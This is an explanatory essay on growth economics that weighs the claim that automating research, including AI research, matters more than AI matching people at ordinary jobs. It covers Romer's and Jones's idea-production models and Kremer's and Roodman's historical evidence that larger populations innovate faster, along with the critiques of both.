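# The argument that automating research matters more than matching humans at ordinary jobs

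## The claim and the economic terms it depends on

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often build their predictions around a single milestone, usually general task parity, the point at which AI performs about as well as people across the ordinary paid tasks of the economy. Some forecasters prefer to watch for the automation of idea production, which is research and invention of every kind that yields new knowledge able to raise productivity. They point to a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems to do research, and those systems find more ideas.

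Suppose one company builds an AI that can do most office and factory jobs. It processes invoices, answers customers, drives forklifts and assembles gearboxes about as well as people do, but it cannot design a better gearbox. Another company builds an AI that can do everything researchers do, from choosing a question to interpreting the experiment, but it cannot run a warehouse. The office-and-factory AI would change far more working lives in its first year, because research and development (R&D) is a small part of the economy. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts its share at roughly 3 per cent. The research AI would change how fast gearboxes, medicines and AI systems improve, and people who hold the claim expect this to matter more than the effect on jobs before long.

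In practice, automating research and matching humans at ordinary jobs will probably be hard to separate. An AI that could do every job could also do research, and researchers do plenty of ordinary work. The choice of milestone matters only if AI reaches one well before the other.

### Karnofsky's definition and a narrower successor

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, called the research AI a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. He defined it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thought PASTA was more likely to be a collection of systems than a single one, with some writing papers or criticising blueprints, others judging whether the results were original and correct, and "manager" systems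 assigning the work.

Karnofsky wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought "something narrower" than artificial general intelligence would be "plenty", though many people assumed that general intelligence was necessary. Computers in 2021 already helped with innovation but could not do every step, so slow human population growth still limited the pace of innovation, a limit that PASTA would remove.

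PASTA's narrowness is debatable. Its purpose is narrow, but a system that does everything a medical researcher does may need to handle equipment, be patient and work well with colleagues.

More recent work often makes a stronger claim about a smaller field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers only AI research. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper concentrates on software because developers can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas they have to wait for factories to produce better chips. The automation is well under way. The paper cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic showing that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between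 March and August 2026.

If automating AI research is enough to bring about the automation of everything else, the milestone comes earlier and requires much less. A slide presentation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, opens with a quotation to the effect that automated AI engineers would solve whatever still stood in the way of automating the rest. Evidence for this version does not necessarily support Karnofsky's, or vice versa, because improving an algorithm takes mostly computers, while improving a cancer drug takes laboratories and patients.

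### The argument in six premises

Most of the economics behind the claim comes from Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Ideas drive long-run growth. Extra machines raise output for a while, but each one adds less than the last if there is nobody new to use it. Only better ideas keep output per person rising for generation after generation.
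2. Ideas come from minds. The more minds work on research, the faster discoveries arrive.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick off the easy discoveries first, so a steady pace of progress takes a growing number of researchers.
4. The number of human minds no longer rises with output. Until about 1880 a richer world supported more people. Since then families in developed countries have had fewer children as incomes rose.
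5. The number of AI researchers could rise with output. A richer economy can buy more chips and run more copies.
6. Automating research would therefore make growth accelerate again, and matching people at ordinary jobs would not do so to the same degree.

The first four premises are fairly conventional. Together they resemble semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce. Davidson puts about 75 per cent probability on this family of models explaining growth since 1900. Even the economist Matt Clancy, a sceptic, accepted in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a published debate with Besiroglu, that growth models contain such a loop once AI can produce ideas as people do. He doubted whether those models could be trusted so far outside the conditions they were built for, and pointed to the many practical obstacles they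 leave out.

On the fifth premise, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even a workforce that large would not guarantee faster progress, because progress slows if ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

The second half of premise 6 is the weakest part, because it makes a comparison with ordinary jobs, which the first five premises don't cover. Its best support is a result Davidson takes from the growth literature: automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. An AI that took over most jobs and then stopped improving would make the world richer but wouldn't speed up growth for long.

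Full automation of production differs because machines could then build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theoretical models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that this alone would raise growth dramatically. They find that automating R&D would speed up the change but might not produce it in isolation. Davidson's own condition for explosive growth includes rapid automation across goods and services as well as research. The 2021 report is therefore good support for the feedback loop, but much weaker support for ranking research above everything else.

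### Three meanings of "matters more"

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the most direct attack on the claim in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Karnofsky and Davidson are the claim's main defenders. The two sides can end up arguing about different questions, because "matters more" can mean at least three things.

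It can mean *a larger share of economic value*. Erdil and Barnett have the simpler case on this reading. The economy spends far more on ordinary labour than on research, so a technology that replaces labour in general has more to replace. They add that a company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit, and so has less reason to use its AI for research. But this also counts against their case, because if most of the benefit goes to other people, spending on research understates what research is worth.

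"Matters more" can mean a greater change in the rate of progress. The two camps are closer on this than their titles suggest. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology which fully automated R&D, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. This would be an enormous change, since output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. But they object that the same technology would add more if people used it across the whole economy.

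The claim can also mean that automated research is *a better milestone for dating transformation*, which was Karnofsky's main concern. A milestone can be useful for this even if it has little economic weight when it arrives. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines and added very little to national output, but they were still worth a forecaster's attention. The milestone's usefulness depends on whether it comes before the wider changes. Chan and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Erdil and Barnett expect a large share of conventional jobs to be automated first. If Erdil and Barnett are right, automated research will arrive too late to give early warning of upheaval in the labour market.

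The date of either milestone also depends on how the milestone is defined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatability, when AI could do the research as well as people at equal cost, from automation, when organisations hand the work over to AI. Regulation or slow adoption could delay automation by years after automatability.

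### Output, productivity and elasticity

*The Duplicator*, Karnofsky's essay about a machine that copies people, gives the standard account that an economy's output depends on its labour, capital and productivity. In a furniture workshop where ten workers use ten machines to make 100 chairs a day, the chairs are the output, the workers supply the labour, and the machines are the capital. If somebody invents a better joint, and the same workers and machines now make 110 chairs a day, productivity has risen by 10 per cent.

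If the owner instead opens an identical second workshop, output doubles to 200 chairs and productivity stays the same. If both workshops use the new joint, output reaches 220, because both can use the same design at once.

Machines are an accumulable input because their owner can sell the chairs they make and buy more machines. Workers were also accumulable, in a loose sense, as long as greater output led to larger populations. Premise 5 is, in effect, the claim that AI would make labour accumulable again.

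An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 10 per cent more workers in the same workshop produce about 5 per cent more chairs, the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.5.

Much of the later dispute depends on a different measure, the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Taxis and human drivers have an elasticity near zero, because extra cars are no use without extra drivers. Two brands of petrol are close to perfect substitutes, so their elasticity is very high.

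When the elasticity of substitution between AI work and human work is below 1, the human part of a job is a bottleneck, an input that limits output however abundant everything else becomes. If a job needs both kinds of work in equal measure, and AI work increases 100-fold while human work stays fixed, the formula economists normally use shows how much the elasticity matters. At 0.5, output almost doubles, and no further amount of AI work could push it past double. At 1, output rises tenfold. At 2, it rises about thirtyfold and has no ceiling.

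Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1, which is why accumulating capital has never sustained growth on its own. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same measure to AI research, treating computing power for experiments and researchers' thinking as the two inputs. If that elasticity is well below 1, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

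### Exponential and ever-faster growth

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, doubles again in the next 35, and is eight times its original size after 105. In ever-faster growth, the rate itself rises. If the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the economy is eight times its original size after about 61 years and becomes infinite by year 70, which is impossible for a real economy. Davidson answers that such models stop applying well before then, as physical limits set in, but can still be informative about the years before those limits.

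The growth rate of world output has tended to rise over the very long run. By Davidson's figures, it took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double it in under three years. Growth could therefore accelerate for decades without becoming explosive in this sense.

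What separates exponential from ever-faster growth is an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues ask how the yearly flow of new ideas responds when the stock of existing ideas rises, with the number of human researchers and the supply of chips held fixed. Suppose the stock stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, so that it grows by 10 per cent. Everything then depends on how many they add once the stock has doubled to 200:

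| New ideas a year at a stock of 200 | Growth rate | Elasticity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5% | below 1 | growth fizzles out |
| 20 | 10% | exactly 1 | growth stays exponential |
| 30 | 15% | above 1 | growth keeps getting faster |

In ordinary industries the elasticity is well below 1, which is premise 3 in numerical form. AI might raise it, because better algorithms make better AI researchers, which add to the flow of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI research has passed that threshold. In their model, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and it has been rising.

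## How growth models link researchers, ideas and output

The thresholds that AI forecasters argue over come from a small part of growth theory. Economists developed this part to explain how incomes in rich countries have risen at a steady rate for so long. It combines an explanation of why a new idea is worth more than a new machine with an equation for how fast researchers find new ideas.

### Why a design differs from a machine

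Most of what an economy uses is rival, like a forklift that only one person can drive at a time. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it at once. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for the work.

The furniture maker who opened a second workshop could reuse the same design. In Romer's example, a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. An identical second factory using the same design would double the output. If the firm had also doubled the engineers' time to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 200,000 of the better drives a year, providing three times the original storage from twice the inputs.

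Let A stand for ideas, X for all the rival inputs, and F(A, X) for the output they produce. Copying the factory doubles the rival inputs and the output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, then doubling the ideas as well must more than double output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Romer had forerunners. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that information ought to be free, since reusing it costs nothing, but that a price of zero would give nobody a reason to produce it. Karl Shell used the copying argument in 1973. Romer's contribution, according to Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, was to put nonrivalry at the centre and see how much followed from it. (Charles Jones, whose work runs through the rest of this subject, is not the Benjamin Jones who estimated research's share of the economy.)

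Skills are a kind of knowledge, but they are rival. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, that person can only be in one place at a time, and their skill is lost when they die. AI blurs Romer's distinction between rival skills and nonrival ideas, because a developer can copy a trained model about as easily as a blueprint, although each running copy still needs its own chips.

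In these models, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Imagine a country with a million workers, a million computers and one spreadsheet program. If the workforce doubles, the country has to buy another million computers to keep one for each worker, but nobody has to write the spreadsheet program again. In the simplest version of the model, output equals the stock of ideas, A, multiplied by the number of people making goods, so output per person rises in proportion to A however many people there are.

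This is also why a growing population can sustain growth through ideas but not through machines. Adding car workers produces more cars but leaves the number of cars per worker unchanged, whereas everybody can use all the ideas that additional researchers find.

The relevant number of researchers is the world total. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, warns against applying the model to one country at a time, because a country like Luxembourg relies on inventions from elsewhere.

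### The research equation

A patent can stop a rival from making the inventor's widget, but it can't stop other inventors from studying the patent and learning from it. Romer therefore assumed that every researcher can draw on the whole stock of ideas, and later models kept the assumption. The standard equation for the growth of that stock is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

- **A** is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists use productivity as the measure.
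- **R** is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers.
- **θ** is a constant that sets how productive research is to begin with.
- **λ**, the parallelisation exponent, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because some of them make the same discoveries.
- **β**, the difficulty exponent, sets how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled. If it is 3, they achieve an eighth.

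Many papers, including Jones's early ones, count new ideas instead of percentage growth and write φ for 1 − β. The equation then becomes: new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ. It is the same equation with both sides multiplied by A, but it brings out something that the β version hides. Here φ is the elasticity from the earlier example, in which researchers add 10 ideas a year to a stock of 100. Once the stock reaches 200, the same researchers do as follows:

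| β | φ | New ideas a year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.25% |

At a β of 0.5, researchers find more ideas each year than they used to, because earlier discoveries help with later ones, but growth still slows. "Ideas are getting harder to find" therefore means that a given number of researchers raises productivity by a smaller percentage, not necessarily that they find fewer ideas. The yearly number of new ideas falls only when β is above 1.

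### Steady growth takes a growing workforce

For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the research equation has to stay constant, which means that R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. If researchers increase at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ × g_R. If ideas increase at a rate g_A, then A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives the steady state:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The economy tends towards this rate. When productivity grows faster, research gets harder more quickly than the workforce expands, so growth slows down. When productivity grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up.

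If λ = 1, β = 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity grows by a third of that rate, about 1.3 per cent a year, and doubles in 52 years. The number of researchers must rise eightfold over that time, because 2 to the power 3 is 8.

If the number of researchers stops growing, the existing workforce keeps making discoveries, but each is harder than the last and there are no extra people to make up for it. Productivity growth halves within 25 years, to about 0.7 per cent a year, and is below 0.3 per cent after a century. By then productivity is 71 per cent above its starting level. Had the workforce kept growing, productivity would have been almost four times its starting level. Progress never stops altogether, but the next doubling takes 175 years instead of 52.

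A shrinking research workforce is worse still. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a steady rate, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. With the numbers above and a decline of 1 per cent a year, productivity could never rise more than 71 per cent above its starting level. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario, in which living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

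Neither θ nor the share of people who work in research appears in the steady-state formula. Doubling the research workforce once, then letting it grow at the old rate, therefore raises growth only temporarily. If λ/β is one-third, the level of productivity ends up permanently 26 per cent higher. With the same ratio, even a one-time thousandfold increase in researchers would eventually raise productivity tenfold and leave growth at its old rate. A tenfold gain would transform any economy, but a permanent acceleration depends on whether, and how steeply, the number of AI researchers keeps rising as ideas accumulate.

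Growth can take a long time to settle to its steady state. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2 per cent to a steady state of 1 per cent if β is 3, and about two centuries if β is 0.2.

### Romer's fixed workforce and Jones's objection

Romer's own equation did not require a growing workforce. It set β at zero and λ at 1, so the growth rate of ideas was θ × R. A fixed number of researchers would keep productivity growing at the same rate forever, and 10 per cent more of them would make growth permanently 10 per cent faster. Research subsidies could therefore raise the growth rate permanently.

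Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". His justification was that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out. Whether they would was an empirical question that the theory couldn't resolve.

Jones (1995) found that the number of scientists and engineers in R&D had grown exponentially while growth rates had stayed flat. A later paper, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), reports that the number of researchers in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States combined grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1993, or about eightfold overall. By Romer's equation, productivity growth should also have risen about eightfold, but it stayed roughly flat and may even have fallen slightly.

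In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones modified Romer's model to fit this evidence by letting β be greater than zero, which produces the steady state described above. He concluded that long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had reached the same conclusion in the 1960s, but it had attracted little attention.

Jones also makes a more theoretical objection to assuming that β is zero. If it were, Romer's most important insight, that ideas are nonrival, would hardly matter. Even if ideas were rival, like machines, a fixed group of researchers could increase them exponentially and so keep income per person rising.

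Several economists tried to reconcile the data with the idea that a fixed workforce can produce steady growth. Alwyn Young (1995), in *Growth without scale effects*, accepted Jones's evidence and changed the model to fit it. In such models, a larger economy has more kinds of product, and its researchers spread across them. If the population and the number of products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Total research effort can then rise eightfold without growth accelerating, even though β is zero for each product.

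Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If the population doubles and the number of products rises by only half, each product gets a third more researchers and growth speeds up, which is the prediction that had already failed. If the number of products triples, each one gets a third fewer researchers. As that continues, improvement of individual products fades, and long-run growth depends on population growth again. The theory doesn't explain why the proportion should be exact. Later studies of single products and firms have also found β above zero, but these models need it to be zero.

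Trammell and Korinek describe another possibility, which is harder to dismiss. λ, like β, may be close to zero, because experiments have to follow one another and extra researchers can do little to speed them up. An eightfold rise in researchers would then leave growth roughly unchanged, as in the data. The usual estimates can't rule this out, because they give only the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. If so, automating research would raise growth towards a ceiling and hold it there, unless AI systems turn out to be much better than people at working in parallel.

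Romer's equation would be the most favourable for the claim that automating research matters most. It sets β to zero, so any steady increase in the number of AI researchers makes growth accelerate. In Jones's semi-endogenous model, a steady increase brings only steady growth, and acceleration requires a strong enough feedback from ideas to researchers. Forecasters who use this model therefore make the claim harder to support. They also assume that β stays the same as ideas accumulate, though Jones sees no obvious reason why it should. Ideas may be easier to find in some periods than in others, and may eventually run out. The assumption of a constant β matters little for a forecast of ordinary growth over the next 20 years, but it matters a great deal for one in which AI multiplies productivity a hundredfold.

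### Where American growth has come from

The steady-state formula seems to predict far too little growth for the United States. If the labour force grows by 1 per cent a year and λ/β is one-third, productivity should grow by about 0.3 per cent a year, but income per person has grown by about 2 per cent. Jones argues that this is because the country has not been in a steady state.

The 2002 paper broke down the growth of American output per hour between 1950 and 1993, and attributed less than 20 per cent of it to the growing workforce of the five research-heavy countries. Jones's 2022 review repeats the exercise in rounder numbers for income per person since the 1950s:

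| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A rising share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100 per cent |
| Rising education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Better allocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 | Nothing is left to gain once everyone is in the right job |
| A rising share of people in paid work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100 per cent |
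| Population growth | 0.3 | No limit within the model |

Jones describes population growth as accounting for around 20 per cent of the total, and everything else for more than 80 per cent. The rounded figures give 15 and 85 per cent, the numbers in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023). Additional machinery contributes nothing separately because the ratio of capital to output has barely changed.

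Rising education added about half a percentage point a year to worker productivity during the twentieth century, because average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade and each extra year makes a worker roughly 5 to 7 per cent more productive. Jones gives Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, as an example of badly allocated talent. She graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only private-sector job she was offered was as a legal secretary. White men's share of American doctors, lawyers and managers fell from 94 per cent in 1960 to 60 per cent in 2010.

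New ideas account for the remaining 1 percentage point, but how Jones divides it between population growth and the rising share of researchers is less certain. Only the contribution of ideas is measured, and there are two unknowns, so Jones assumes that λ/β is one-third. The count of researchers is doubtful too. Official figures put less than 1 per cent of the workforce in research, and because they cover only people with the equivalent of a four-year degree, they probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. If companies always did a lot of informal research and have merely started to record it, the true rise in research is smaller than the figures suggest.

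The main result holds up fairly well despite this problem. In the 2002 paper, population growth still explains just 25 per cent of the total even if the share of workers in research grew only half as fast as measured. The evidence for the talent figure is weaker. Jones "pencils in" the 0.3 points from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Other work finds that American manufacturers have become worse at allocating resources, though much of that decline may be measurement error.

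American growth has been remarkably steady, although growth that depends on temporary sources ought to fade gradually. Jones's explanation is that the sources themselves kept rising steadily. Doubling the share of workers in research once makes growth jump and then fade. But if the share rises by the same percentage every year, growth gets an equal push each year and stays constant, at a rate well above what the economy can sustain. From the growth figures alone, an economist couldn't tell this apart from a true steady state until the share stopped rising.

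How soon that happens varies a lot between the sources. Education has already levelled off, and Americans born in recent decades get no more schooling than those born in the 1970s. The share of workers in research can rise much further. If it started at 1 per cent and rose by 2 per cent a year, the rate that Jones infers, it would take about 230 years to reach the whole workforce. Jones allows that these trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years. Growth from these sources is "temporary" in the sense that it has arithmetic limits, but the model doesn't predict a slowdown by any particular date.

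Once all the temporary sources ran out, only the 0.3 percentage points from population growth would remain. Incomes would then take more than 200 years to double, instead of 35. Even that assumes the labour force keeps growing by 1 per cent a year, but women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed for a stable population. The research workforce is already growing more slowly. In the United States it grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 per cent a year from 2003 to 2018.

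Many people who could do research still don't. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and women made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016. Jones considers a sevenfold increase in the world's research workforce as poorer countries develop. If λ/β is one-third, incomes would eventually be about 1.9 times as high, and if half of that effect arrived within a century, it would raise annual growth by up to 0.4 percentage points. This extra growth would eventually stop because the supply of people is finite.

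## Historical evidence that larger populations innovate faster

Modern data are a poor test of whether more people produce more ideas, because research workforces have grown steadily for decades, along with schooling and much else. Population has varied far more over the long run, rising from perhaps 125,000 a million years ago to several billion today. If more people mean faster progress, a change that large should have left traces.

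### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a model on two assumptions. One is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Because any number of people can use the same invention, doubling the population then doubles the rate at which everyone's technology improves. The other, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, the extra food lets the population grow until income per person falls back to its earlier level.

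Land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less to the harvest. Let s be land's share of output, which Kremer puts at up to about a third. At a third, a 10 per cent improvement in technology ends up supporting 33 per cent more people at the old standard of living. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology. With P for population and g for each person's inventiveness, the model is:

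growth rate of A = g × P

growth rate of P = (1/s) × growth rate of A = (g/s) × P

The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population. When the population doubles, so does its growth rate, which means growth keeps accelerating.

This version sets the difficulty exponent β at zero, as Romer did. Kremer also tried Jones's more general research equation, which makes population growth proportional to P^(λ − sβ), where s is land's share. If λ and β are both 1 and s is a third, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59 per cent instead of 100. Growth keeps accelerating as long as λ/β is larger than s. Growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, because each improvement increases the number of people looking for the next one.

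Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates of world population from one million BC through the 1980s. At the average growth rate before 10,000 BC, population would have taken at least 95,000 years to double. The doubling time was about 1,900 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, about 950 years from AD 1 to 1600, and 35 years in the 1960s. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight.

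Postwar growth is evidence against the idea that the acceleration came from existing technology speeding up further progress, regardless of population. Kremer calculated that this explanation would require β to be about −3, so that every doubling of technology made progress eight times faster. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration.

### Roodman's curve

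Population is a poor measure of technology once people start getting richer. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, therefore uses world economic output. The series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people each with a subsistence income of $400 a year, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Roodman let the growth rate depend on output raised to some power. A power of zero gives exponential growth, and a positive power makes the growth rate rise as output grows. The model also includes random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, whose effects carry forward. The best-fitting power was about 0.55, so doubling the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent.

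Actual history lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 10,000 histories that Roodman simulated. The simulated shocks make a big difference to when growth explodes. In one plotted run, it exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

When the model is run forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. A later version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), gives the same median. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory implies. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of an explosion.

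Such projections have a bad record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked eight years later and has fallen since.

Roodman's model also fits the modern period badly. When it is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. In the same exercise, output in 1870 and 1913 falls above the 90th percentile, and every percentile since 1990 has been low. The model's median forecast for 2020 was 7 per cent growth, about twice the average of the previous two decades. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century probably broke with the earlier pattern.

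### Guesswork in the early figures

Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Roodman's early output figures depend on similar population estimates. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. For example, the atlas gives populations for Burma back to 400 BC, but the earliest evidence it cites is a count of houses in 1783.

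The guesses also reflect what the atlas's compilers expected to find. They defended a low figure for AD 1 partly because it fit the smooth exponential curve they thought population had followed. This could bias Kremer's test in either direction. Smoothing hides acceleration, but a low figure for AD 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it, which is the pattern Kremer's model predicts.

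In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He refitted the population data up to 1700 and found a power between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data also fit steady exponential growth. The power became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, it was positive even with data ending earlier, but mostly because of one data point, for the period when farming began.

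The early figures don't establish that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, but they don't rule it out, since the top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's 0.55.

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition explains the record at least as well. On this view, growth was slow for thousands of years, then settled at a higher rate after something changed around the Industrial Revolution. Possible causes include fossil fuels, better institutions and organised science. Fitting a curve to an economy with no growth until 1700 and 2 per cent a year afterwards would also produce a positive power, so the good fit over the whole period doesn't favour either account.

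Garfinkel adds that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration if its parameters come from more recent data. With Jones's value of one-third for λ/β and a land share of one-third, the model is exactly at the threshold for acceleration and predicts ordinary exponential growth. With a land share of one-tenth, which Kremer also considers, it still predicts acceleration.

### The replies to Garfinkel

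The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but still thought continuous acceleration more likely than a series of separate exponential eras. The separate-eras model needs more adjustable parameters, and growth rose gradually after 1500, where the data are better.

Christiano also showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, growth at the same rate would have increased it 13,000-fold over the 10,000 years before AD 1. The atlas shows an increase of about 42-fold, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is close enough to 42 that growth may not have accelerated at all.

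Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual. American crops such as maize and potatoes had raised populations across Europe and Asia after 1500, and this could happen only once. China was a harder case for Kremer's model. It had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet it made almost no technological progress while Britain industrialised. Christiano was willing to treat this as noise, since a few centuries either way is a small error in a model covering ten thousand years. That is a fair defence of the long-run pattern, but it implies that population does little to predict when or where a breakthrough will happen.

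Garfinkel also took the theory to an extreme, which he admitted was unfair. The theory implies that if there had been as many hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC as there are people today, they would soon have innovated faster than the modern world, because they would have had as many inventors and easier discoveries to make. Roodman answered the general complaint by saying that "technology" in these models includes institutions and culture, which may also improve faster when more societies are trying things out.

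Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of its industry. Even a brilliant advance in manufacturing would hardly have raised total output in 1300, because most of the economy was farming. Slow growth in output therefore doesn't prove that people were inventing little.

The two sides disagree more about past growth than about future growth. Roodman was open to the idea that growth had risen in jumps, but noted that two past jumps would be a reason to expect a third. Garfinkel agreed that this reasoning would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, whose case for watching research automation draws on the same history, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

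### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer had a second test that does not rely on ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between several parts of the world. If they started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. Kremer compared them in 1500, just after Columbus's first voyages:

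| Region | Land (million km²) | People (million) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but by Kremer's account they lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

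Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. These odds apply to the ranking of technology. The ranking by density is less clear, because the range for Tasmania includes Australia's figure. Kremer attributes this to Australia's deserts.

The ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that population caused it. Anything else that increases with land area, such as the number of wild plants and animals suitable for farming, would produce the same ranking. Kremer also knew the ranking before he devised the test. The extinction on Flinders Island shows that a tiny group is fragile, but not that it invents more slowly.

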